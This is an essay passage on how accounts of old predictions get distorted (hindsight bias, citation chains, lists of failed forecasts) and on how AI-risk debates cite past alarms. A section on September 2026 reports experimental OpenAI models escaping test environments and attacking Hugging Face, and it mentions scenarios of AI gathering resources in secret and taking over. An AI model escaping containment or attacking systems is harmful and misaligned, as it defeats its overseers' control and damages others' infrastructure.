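Zhao's version leaves out the most important fact, that the scientists investigated the danger and concluded it was not real before they tested the bomb. Fermi took bets on the end of the world just before the explosion, but he was joking. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* begins with the same bet and immediately explains that Bethe had found igniting the atmosphere almost certainly impossible. The episode is a better precedent for Tegmark's proposal than for Zhao's warning. However, the physicists had well-tested equations for fusion and radiation, and nobody has anything comparable for the behaviour of a very powerful AI.

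### Did Asilomar avert a danger?

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest types of work.

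The conference agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. It recommended against a few experiments altogether. The US government issued rules based on these ideas in 1976.

People who want AI developers to restrain themselves often treat Asilomar as a model, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at the same place. Asilomar is a good example of scientists pausing their own work while they considered a danger, but there is little support for the stronger claim that they averted a disaster. No epidemic followed, but because of the preparedness paradox, it is hard to tell whether the precautions prevented one or the danger was small, as with Y2K.

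Later evidence suggests that most of the precautions were unnecessary. In the late 1970s American government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the bacteria much less infectious than the virus itself. The authorities then relaxed the rules in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Researchers did far more of this work under the looser rules, and in 2008 Berg wrote that none of it, as far as anyone knew, had harmed public health.

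This does not make the pause a mistake, since nobody had these results in 1974. The restrictions on the most dangerous experiments, such as putting genes for powerful toxins into bacteria, may also have prevented accidents.

### Are the errors as common or as large?

Most of these stories depend on somebody's memory.

| Story | Date of the event | Who recorded it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford calls atomic power moonshine | 1933 | Reporters, within days |
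| Rutherford's speech gives Szilard his idea | 1933 | Szilard, around 1960 |
| Wright expects no flight for fifty years | 1901 | Wright, in 1908 |
| Fermi gives a chain reaction a 10 percent chance | 1939 | Szilard, about twenty years later |
| Compton sets a limit of three in a million | 1942–45 | Buck, in 1959 |

All the popular versions except Wright's contain a significant error or go beyond the evidence, and each of those errors makes the case for caution look stronger. Mistakes are common on this side too, but most are smaller than the claim that all climate scientists predicted an ice age, and none involves a forgery like the false *Time* cover. The largest is the claim that physicists tested the bomb while believing it might destroy the world.

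This is too little evidence to show which side makes more mistakes. These stories and the failed alarms are all famous, and people may have checked them because they already looked doubtful. A fair comparison would need a large sample of the precedents each side cites, chosen by the same rule and checked by people who did not know which side had cited them.

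## How do false accounts of old predictions form and spread?

Most false accounts of old predictions form gradually, as people misremember a forecast, shorten it, cite it without reading it, or leave out cases that don't fit. Few of these people are lying, and forgeries like the false *Time* cover are unusual. Psychologists have tested how people misremember predictions, but research on the other causes mostly concerns health risks and medical papers. Applying that research to old predictions is an inference, although accounts of some predictions, such as the *Newsweek* article on cooling, have changed in the same ways.

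### Remembering one's own forecasts

President Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union in May. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; journal version 1975), Fischhoff and Beyth used these trips to test how well people remember their own predictions. Students at two Israeli universities gave a probability for each of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once.

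The students did not know that a memory test would follow. Weeks or months later, the researchers asked them to give the same numbers again or, if they had forgotten, the numbers they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

116 students took part in both stages. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three months or more, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For events they thought had not happened, 57 percent mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, a result that could easily be due to chance.

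Some of the errors were large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers about events that students thought had happened. For a student who had originally said 30 percent, the line gives a remembered probability of

$$54 + 0.37 \times 30 \approx 65\ \text{percent}$$

This is only a rough guide, because some of the points the line is based on come from five or fewer answers. The sample was also incomplete, since only about half of the students who made predictions attended the second class and just 23 of the others answered by post.

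The students reported that a tenth of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen. But hardly any of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that people who forget such surprises will not learn to expect more of them.

This experiment only partly explains how people misremember famous failed predictions. Most of those predictions were about events that did not happen, and the students' memories were least biased about such events. Hindsight bias would also make the old alarm look milder than it was, because someone who expected an ice age in 1972 should later remember having been less sure of it. The bias therefore cannot explain why people believe that all climate scientists predicted an ice age. It may explain why so many people now feel that anyone could have foreseen that Y2K would cause no serious problems.

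### How large is hindsight bias?

Hindsight bias is modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17, which is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than do about 65 percent of people who don't know it.

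Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was larger for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river, than for real events. Studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find a smaller effect, so warning people about it may not help much.

Attempts to repeat another of Fischhoff's experiments from 1975 have had mixed results. In that experiment, people read about an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some learned how it ended, and everyone estimated how likely each possible ending had been. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. One failure, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. The description of the other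 failure, from 2024, is so similar that the two may not be independent.

None of these replications tested whether people remember their own predictions. A 2026 study, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, came closer. Its 399 participants rated their confidence before a task and later tried to remember the rating. Their memories had shifted towards their actual performance by 0.36 standard deviations, close to the average in the older studies.

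### How experts defend their forecasts

Experts misremember their own forecasts too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts over about two decades and published the results in 2005. Menand writes in *Everybody's an Expert*, a review of Tetlock's book, that the experts routinely claimed to have been more confident in the actual outcome than their recorded predictions showed. Some became defensive when Tetlock's researchers pointed this out.

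Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes were less prone to hindsight bias. They were also more willing to change their minds. Tetlock calculated how far a surprising result should have shifted each expert's beliefs, given the odds the expert had stated beforehand. Foxes moved about 59 percent of that distance and hedgehogs 19 percent. If an expert's confidence in a theory should have fallen from 80 to 40 percent, a typical fox's would have fallen to about 56 percent and a typical hedgehog's only to about 72. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

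Tetlock also recorded the experts' excuses. They said that they had almost been right, that only their timing was off, that an unforeseeable shock had changed the outcome, or that they had made the safer mistake. Any of these can be true. Ehrlich said his timing had been off, and so did Hinton about radiologists. Hinton has the better case, because the technology did keep improving. But if a forecaster always has an excuse, no outcome can count against the forecast, and later readers who rely on the forecaster's own account will accept the excuse along with the forecast.

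### Passing a message along

A forecast usually reaches the public through a chain of people, each of whom knows only what the previous person said. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a laboratory version of this process, which he called serial reproduction. One person read a text and wrote it down from memory, the next person read only that version and did the same, and so on.

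The texts became shorter and more conventional as people retold them. Bartlett noticed that names and numbers were usually lost within a few retellings, and that conclusions were sometimes reversed. Similar losses would make a prediction hard to judge, because a reader needs the forecaster's name, the date and the probability. But Bartlett mostly presented examples and did not measure how often each change occurred.

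The psychologist Mehdi Moussaïd and his colleagues measured how messages about risk changed as they passed along chains of ten people. According to PsyPost's *risk perception social exchange can amplify subjective fears*, the first person in each chain read six media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, then told the second person about it, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from chain to chain, according to the abstract reproduced by Bownds (2015). People's impressions of how dangerous triclosan was were passed on better than the facts, because people adjusted the message to fit what they already believed and so influenced the next person.

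The researchers then simulated this process on a computer and found that small initial biases tended to grow, even when the original message contradicted them. Their paper, *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), links this to "often unnecessary fears and anxieties". The same process could equally spread unnecessary calm among people who start out calm.

Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills ran a similar experiment with messages about nuclear power and food additives (*Bad News Has Wings*, 2018). The messages became more negative as people passed them on. The sixth person in each chain also received the original, balanced text, but this did not reverse the change.

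Reassurance sometimes spreads further than alarm. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a game in which players connected in a network could signal to their neighbours that a disaster was coming or that they were safe. In the first round with a real disaster, false signals of safety spread further than true warnings. Warnings did better only after people had played a round.

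None of these chains involved a dated forecast. The closest evidence for predictions comes from documented cases, such as the 1960 doomsday paper. Within fifteen days, retellings had left out the condition attached to its forecast. Such cases show that conditions get dropped, but not how often, because people rarely write about forecasts that newspapers repeated correctly.

### Citation distortion

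Errors can spread through scientific papers, although citations should make them easier to catch than errors in gossip. *Citation distortion* is a change in a claim's meaning or strength as later authors cite one another instead of the original source. The best-known study of it is *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009). Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, examined the claim that muscle fibres in people with the disease inclusion body myositis contain abnormal amounts of beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped 675 citations between them.

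Ten of the papers had data that bore directly on the claim. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it and received 94 percent of the citations. The other six weakened or contradicted it and received 6 percent. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the rest, where a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the laboratory behind the four supporting papers. One of these was never cited by the laboratory's own members, who cited other papers with data on the claim 104 times. People ignored the unfavourable results without refuting them.

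Greenberg found two other ways in which weak evidence came to look strong. The first was amplification, in which authors cite reviews that contain no data of their own. If one paper cites a second, which cites a third, this creates more chains of citations supporting the claim but adds no evidence. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold, while the number of such chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by one research group were part of 95 percent of the chains.

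The other was a change in meaning. One paper found the proteins in only a "few fibres" in two of its five patients, but later papers cited it as having "confirmed" the claim. Another suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later paper cited it as showing that the deposits come first. May's retelling of Richard's list of 1970s climate papers similarly changed the list's meaning.

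Greenberg studied a single claim, so his results do not show how common the problem is. Others have found it elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes "a frenzy of mutual citation" among authors who believed in the operation. An article that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations in that network. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two popular irrigation figures through thousands of documents, looking for citation chains that end in a document that gives no source for the figure or does not mention it.

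### How often do scientists misreport their sources?

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in medical papers, meaning any claims attributed to a source, whether or not they used the source's words. It estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations misreported their source, including 8.0 percent that did so seriously. A minor error might turn 42 abscesses in 40 patients into "42 patients", while in a serious error the source does not support the claim at all.

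The two researchers' earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total much higher, at 25.4 percent. Some of the older studies had counted references, although a paper may cite the same reference several times. The new review corrects for this, which lowers the figure for the earlier set of studies to 17.0 percent. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in quotation accuracy since the 1980s.

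Even a low error rate matters in a long chain. If each author has an 8 percent chance of seriously misreporting the one before, and the errors are independent, the chance that a claim survives five steps without one is

$$0.92^{5} \approx 0.66$$

so about a third of such chains would contain a serious error. These rates come from medicine, where authors know that specialists will read their work. Nobody has measured the rate for old predictions, but there is no obvious reason to expect newspaper columnists and bloggers to do better.

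People who write about AI risk make such errors too, even when the subject is hindsight bias. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* credits Fischhoff and Beyth with the experiment on the Gurkha war, but the paper he cites is about Nixon's trips and does not mention the Gurkhas. Fischhoff described the Gurkha experiment in a different paper published the same year. The mistake barely affects Yudkowsky's argument, since both experiments are about hindsight, but a reader who checks the cited paper will not find the experiment he describes. A text for intelligence analysts from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes the Nixon experiment and gives the 84 percent figure correctly.

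### Lists of failed predictions

Even accurate quotations can mislead if someone has collected only failed predictions, and people can do this without intending to deceive. In her talks, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop used to cite three twin studies that found that genes strongly influence children's language disorders. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, she admits that for a year or two she forgot to mention a fourth study with very different results, although she had worked with its authors.

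People who compile failed predictions deliberately leave out the correct ones. Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky's *The Experts Speak* (1984), a popular example, contains hundreds of confident statements that turned out to be wrong. Nobody publishes a similar book of correct predictions that next year would be much like this one. A collection of failures cannot show how reliable experts are, because it omits the total number of forecasts. Fifty failures would be a failure rate of 50 percent if there were 100 forecasts, but 0.5 percent if there were 10,000.

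Some of the most popular entries are also false. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers", but nobody has found a record from the time. IBM has suggested that the story comes from a shareholders' meeting in April 1953, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., described a sales trip for a new computer. The company had shown its plans to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and received 18. If this is the origin, people changed the speaker and the date, and turned a report of higher demand than expected into a forecast of very low demand.

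Others did hold the opinion that people attribute to Watson. Vivian Bowden, who sold some of the first British computers, recalled that the mathematician Douglas Hartree told him in about 1951 that three machines would be enough for the whole country. This is also a recollection, but it comes from the person who heard the remark.

Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, is often said to have declared in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". In the 1980s, the librarian Samuel Sass traced the quotation to a 1981 book of facts and fallacies. Duell's report for 1899 recorded a large rise in the number of patents. An office boy says the line in a joke published in the British humour magazine *Punch* in 1899.

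Some entries on these lists are true. In January 1920 an editorial in the *New York Times* mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum. The *Times* printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. But readers can't easily tell an entry like this from the false ones about Watson and Duell, and false entries are often more quotable.

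### Useful stories and weak corrections

People are less likely to check a story that helps their case. The White House official who defended the forged *Time* cover was unusually frank about this, saying that its broader point was accurate. In Greenberg's study, researchers repeated the distorted claim about beta amyloid in applications for government money, where it helped to justify their projects. This doesn't show that they knew the claim was weak.

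Motives are easier to allege than to measure. They may have little to do with people's errors about their own forecasts, since Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded that hindsight bias probably comes mainly from the way people think rather than from a wish to look clever. Motive is a more plausible reason why some stories last. Thousands of forecasts from the 1970s were wrong, and people may keep repeating the few that are still useful in an argument.

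Corrections only partly undo false claims. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found that people generally moved towards the facts. Political scientists had earlier worried that corrections might backfire and strengthen the false belief. A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that false claims still influence people a little after a correction. Corrections worked less well if they came late or if people had already heard the claim several times, and both are usually true when the claim is about a famous old prediction.

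Many people also never see the correction, which is probably how the forged *Time* cover could still fool a president.

### Do AI chatbots spread these stories or correct them?

Chatbots can both create false accounts and spread them. In December 2024 the BBC asked four chatbots 100 questions about the news and had its journalists check the answers. Of the quotations the chatbots attributed to BBC articles, 13 percent were altered or did not appear in the article. The BBC has an interest in showing that chatbots are a poor substitute for its website, but anyone can check a quotation against its source.

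In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee studied a subtler error, in which a summary draws broader conclusions than the scientists did. They compared nearly 5,000 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. A model might, for example, change "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". The odds of such a change were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people, and asking the models to be accurate made it more common. Forecasts lose their conditions in much the same way, so this is the most worrying result for anyone who asks a chatbot what an old paper predicted.

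False references have also appeared in AI research. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those 51 are only about 1 percent of the papers, but all had passed expert review.

The company NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. In August 2025 ten leading chatbots did so 35 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent a year earlier. The rate rose partly because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard designs some of its questions to trick the chatbot, so ordinary users would probably see fewer errors. The models tested are now out of date, and none of the tests was about old predictions.

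Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI model use specific evidence to argue with more than 2,000 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief in the theories fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A follow-up in 2025 found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than who presented it. A belief about what scientists said in 1975 should be easier to change than a conspiracy theory, because it is central to fewer people's worldviews, but this has not yet been tested.

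## How do AI arguments use past alarms, and how much could an accurate record prove?

People usually cite past alarms to argue against slowing or regulating AI, though a few cite the same alarms to argue for caution. Even a perfectly accurate record could not show whether AI is dangerous. It could only give a starting estimate of the risk to someone who knew nothing else, and that estimate would depend heavily on which past cases they counted.

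### Who cites past alarms, and why

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) appeared the same week as Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Its writer begins with Ehrlich's remark that the end would come within 15 years, and suggests that readers could easily mistake the remark for one of Yudkowsky's. The writer wanted to discredit the pause letter, and calls it "ethically ruinous" because slower AI would mean slower discovery of new drugs.

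The writer quotes Yudkowsky's forecast from *Time* with an ellipsis that removes the words limiting it to AI built under anything like current conditions. The writer also blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, though both policies had other, mostly earlier origins. The essay's closest thing to a dated forecast is Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Most of them will start kindergarten around 2028, so the date has not arrived, and "a fair chance" is too vague to score.

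Still, the essay ends with a good question from Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich. He asked how many years the world has to keep not ending before a forecaster admits that "maybe it didn't end because that reason was wrong". Yudkowsky can reply that nobody has yet built the kind of AI he described. But even a forecaster who can't give a date can say what evidence would change their mind.

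James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues more broadly in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that fear of AI is one more in a long line of mistaken panics. He warns that turning norms for responsible AI into law would stifle economies. One of his examples, a commentator's 2019 prediction of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, counts against him. Lewis treats the prediction as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that figure covers only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and the pandemic began by the end of 2019. Lewis also lists the "zombie apocalypse", which no expert predicted, but accepts that nuclear war was a real threat.

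Such comparisons became much more common in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, partly because experimental OpenAI models had broken out of their test environments in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon backed him. Two days after the essay, President Trump declared himself "the Hoax Buster" in posts quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He wrote that the fear of AI destroying the world was even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

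A week later Trump made the track-record argument explicitly. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes his post saying that "the same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years were now saying that AI would. He named nobody who had said both. The twelve years probably come from a 2018 United Nations climate report, which gave 2030 as the deadline, still in the future, for cutting emissions by almost half to limit warming to 1.5°C.

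Trump also had other reasons for opposing regulation, including economic growth and competition with China. He may have chosen the comparison with climate change after making up his mind, so his posts don't show that it affected his decision.

Columnists joined in that month. On 16 September Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped Doesn't Mean That It Can't*, accused AI companies of spreading fear to create a cartel. He linked to a companion piece that called AI doom "Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package", but accepted that AI could do harm, for example by helping governments control information. A day later Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, wrote that scare stories help the industry attract investment. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argued that existing laws, with some changes, were enough. The Spectator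 Australia's *No sacred cows* had already made the comparison with climate change in May, when it observed that the "new Jeremiahs" of AI appeared just as climate alarmism lost its market.

The political scientist John Mueller assembled a better record, mostly of forecasts about war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) quotes the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. This is an unconditional forecast by a named expert. A weaker example is a British prime minister's warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Civilisation survived, but the next war killed tens of millions of people, so the warning was partly right.

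Mueller also complains that current forecasts are impossible to refute. If someone gives AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and nothing happens, they can claim to have been "90 percent right". He is correct that one decade without extinction would be weak evidence. Someone who said 10 percent gave that outcome a 90 percent chance, and someone who said 1 percent gave it a 99 percent chance, so it barely favours the second person. Forecasts of earlier steps toward such a catastrophe are easier to check. In his September essay, Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months. The word "could" makes his forecast harder to refute, but the period ends in September 2027.

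In November, *The Doom Franchise*, by the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), described *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* as forerunners of *AI 2027*. Recht objects to forecasters using charts and simulations to claim authority over political decisions, but he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He thinks AI forecasts are "design documents" for what technology companies want to build. This is an important difference from the famine Ehrlich predicted, which nobody was spending trillions of dollars to bring about.

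Writers on all sides of the AI debate cite Y2K. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and rehired Altman, the columnist Peggy Noonan wanted people to worry more about AI. She wrote in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real* that "we have to focus as if this is Y2K, only real", which implies that the original bug was imaginary. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real, but says that fear of it led to a spending frenzy and that corporations are now profiting from fear of AI. Smith (2026) makes the comparison in the title of *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, and adds below it that the nation needs to modernise "but safely".

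### The argument from failed alarms

These writers rarely explain how past false alarms bear on AI, but they could make a good argument. Most people can't judge the technical case for AI risk, which experts disagree about, but they can look at how earlier warnings of disaster turned out. Many confident, well-qualified people have given warnings that proved wrong.

There are also reasons to expect such failures to continue. Forecasters often extend a trend and underestimate how people will respond to it, as Ehrlich did with farmers and Morgenthau with governments. Lewis adds that frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, so they spread whether or not they are true. A sensible outsider should therefore start with a low estimate of the danger and ask for strong evidence about AI itself before accepting costly restrictions.

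This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't justify Lewis's verdict that the warnings have "no basis in fact". Some writers who share his irritation don't go nearly that far. The policy paper *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* criticises scare tactics at length but acknowledges that calling a reaction a "technopanic" does not make the technology harmless. Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter*, says overconfident predictions are as old as AI research but still finds good reason to take the risks seriously.

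Another problem with the argument is that people sometimes responded to a danger because somebody had warned them about it, as programmers did before 2000. Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If such responses prevented some past disasters, ignoring the next warning would remove one of the causes of the good record.

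### Worries that came true

A Twitter thread argued that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, replied in 2024 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and the reply also appeared in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He compared the argument to saying that because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

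He argues that other worries came true, or should have been greater. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin, and many died or fell ill. Anyone who uses false panics as a guide must therefore show that they are more common than ignored dangers. Even the coffee example fails, because kings and queens feared that revolutionaries would meet in coffee houses, and revolutionaries did meet there.

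Alexander also applied this test to his own side. He had liked Russell's story about Rutherford and Szilard, but realised that it has the same flaw, because one expert's mistake about atomic energy is almost no evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible. He explained that how much an example proves depends on how it was found. Someone who goes looking for false alarms will unsurprisingly find one, so that example should hardly change anyone's mind. An example drawn at random from all past alarms would be slightly stronger evidence.

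Doubters have a good answer to part of this. Alexander chose his examples because they ended badly, so they are no more a fair sample than the coffee thread is. Some of his examples are dangers that people failed to worry about, which shows that people miss some dangers, but not that the alarms they do raise are reliable. To find out how reliable alarms are, somebody would have to collect them before knowing how they turned out, and then count the correct ones. *The Population Bomb* alone would supply one correct alarm and one false one, since Ehrlich was right about lead in petrol and wrong about famine.

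### Which past cases count?

Alexander suspects that nobody has made a proper count, and that making one may be impossible. Researchers have done part of the work for health and the environment. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched for cases where governments acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner later described the results for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

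They found 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four: the American swine flu programme of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, and the science on another third was still unsettled. Sceptics had said that acid rain, one of the real dangers, posed little or no threat, but American government researchers found that it had harmed some sensitive mountain forests.

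This shows that people who complain about false alarms are often wrong about them. It does not show that only 4 alarms in 88 are false, because the researchers began with complaints about false alarms rather than all alarms. They also counted a case only if a government had regulated and scientists were at least 67 percent confident that the danger did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not count, because governments never restricted the vaccine. That rule makes sense in a study of regulation, but a study of how often alarms are right would need to count the vaccine scare as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, but their sample does not support a conclusion that broad.

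A *reference class* is a set of past cases to which someone compares a present case, and AI belongs to many of them. In a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on answering people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", Will Petillo counts only alarms that many relevant experts supported, and comes up with four. He calls the fear that population would outgrow food false, and classes the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have at least partly averted. On this record AI looks worrying. But Petillo admits he made the list from memory, and three of his four verdicts depend on what would have happened if people had not acted.

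A commenter on the same essay compares AI with untested machines, which usually break down early, and with inventors' promises, which usually fail. Judged that way, an AI seems unlikely to run without a serious fault, gather resources in secret and defeat humanity. Neither comparison is silly, and no rule determines which is correct.

### Extinctions leave no survivors

According to an undated article on the Greek news site To Vima, humanity "(so far) has survived the atom bomb", genetic engineering and its own pollution. That record is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would be left to look back on one that included human extinction.

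Suppose that a thousand planets each face ten dangers, and that each danger has an even chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

so about one planet survives. Its historians will find ten warnings of extinction, none of which came true. They would find exactly the same thing on a planet where all ten dangers were imaginary. A perfect record of survival is therefore much less reassuring than it looks, although philosophers disagree about how much a survivor may infer from having survived.

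Doubters can answer the survivorship argument in three ways. First, most of the alarms on their lists were not about extinction. A famine that killed 500 million people, an ice age or a computer collapse would have left many witnesses, so the failure of those forecasts counts as evidence in the usual way. Second, survivors can look for smaller disasters and narrow escapes, which should be common if the dangers are large. Third, the argument removes a reason for confidence without adding evidence that AI is dangerous.

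### A worked example

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a small number of cases. He assumed that, before anyone looks at the cases, every underlying rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. He then averaged these rates, giving more weight to the ones that fit the cases better. If someone looks at ten alarms and finds no real danger, this rule still gives a chance above zero. Dividing the number of real dangers by the number of alarms would give zero, as if a real danger were impossible.

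If the underlying rate of real dangers is *p*, the chance of finding none in ten cases is $(1-p)^{10}$. The weighted average is therefore

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^{10}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{10}\,dp} = \frac{1/132}{1/11} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 8\%$$

In general the answer is

$$\frac{\text{hits}+1}{\text{cases}+2}$$

which is the same as adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record.

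Now suppose someone checks the ten alarms and finds that experts never raised three of them. For two others, the *counterfactual* (what would have happened had people acted differently) is unknown. The checker can drop all five, or drop only the first three and count the other two as real dangers that people averted. The numbers are made up to show how the method works. The last column repeats the calculation with half an imaginary hit and half an imaginary miss, which other statisticians prefer.

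| What goes into the record | Hits | Cases | Laplace's rule | With halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten alarms, none of them real | 0 | 10 | 1/12 = 8% | 5% |
| Three that experts never raised and two unknown cases dropped | 0 | 5 | 1/7 = 14% | 8% |
| Only the three dropped, the two unknown cases counted as averted dangers | 2 | 7 | 3/9 = 33% | 31% |

The choice of reference class affects the estimate more than the arithmetic does. Changing the arithmetic moves the first estimate from 8 to 5 percent and the last from 33 to 31, while changing the cases moves it from 8 to 33. People can also raise or lower the last estimate by adding cases. Adding tobacco, leaded petrol and the ozone hole to the last row makes five hits in ten cases, for which the rule gives 50 percent. Adding twenty failed religious prophecies instead makes two hits in 27 cases, for which it gives 10 percent.

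The second row also shows a weakness of the rule: the estimate rises to 14 percent only because there are fewer cases, although nobody has found a real danger. With no cases at all, the rule gives 50 percent, which is a strange starting estimate for a disaster. Because the rule starts so high, ten false alarms in a row lower the estimate only to about 8 percent, and it takes 98 to reach 1 percent. A short list of failed alarms therefore can't justify near-certainty that the next one is false, even if every entry is accurate.

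The result is also only the chance that the next alarm of the same type concerns a real danger. It isn't the chance of a catastrophe, because people may avert the danger, and it doesn't measure how bad a catastrophe would be.

Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, then remarked that anyone who understood the movements of the heavens would be far more confident than the rule allows. Evidence about AI itself should likewise count for more than the record of other alarms. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not would raise an estimate of 8 percent to 48 percent, and an estimate of 33 percent to 83 percent. Equally strong evidence against the danger would lower those estimates to about 1 and 5 percent. With evidence this strong, the starting estimate still matters, but less than whether the evidence is for or against the danger.

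### Comparing Y2K with AI

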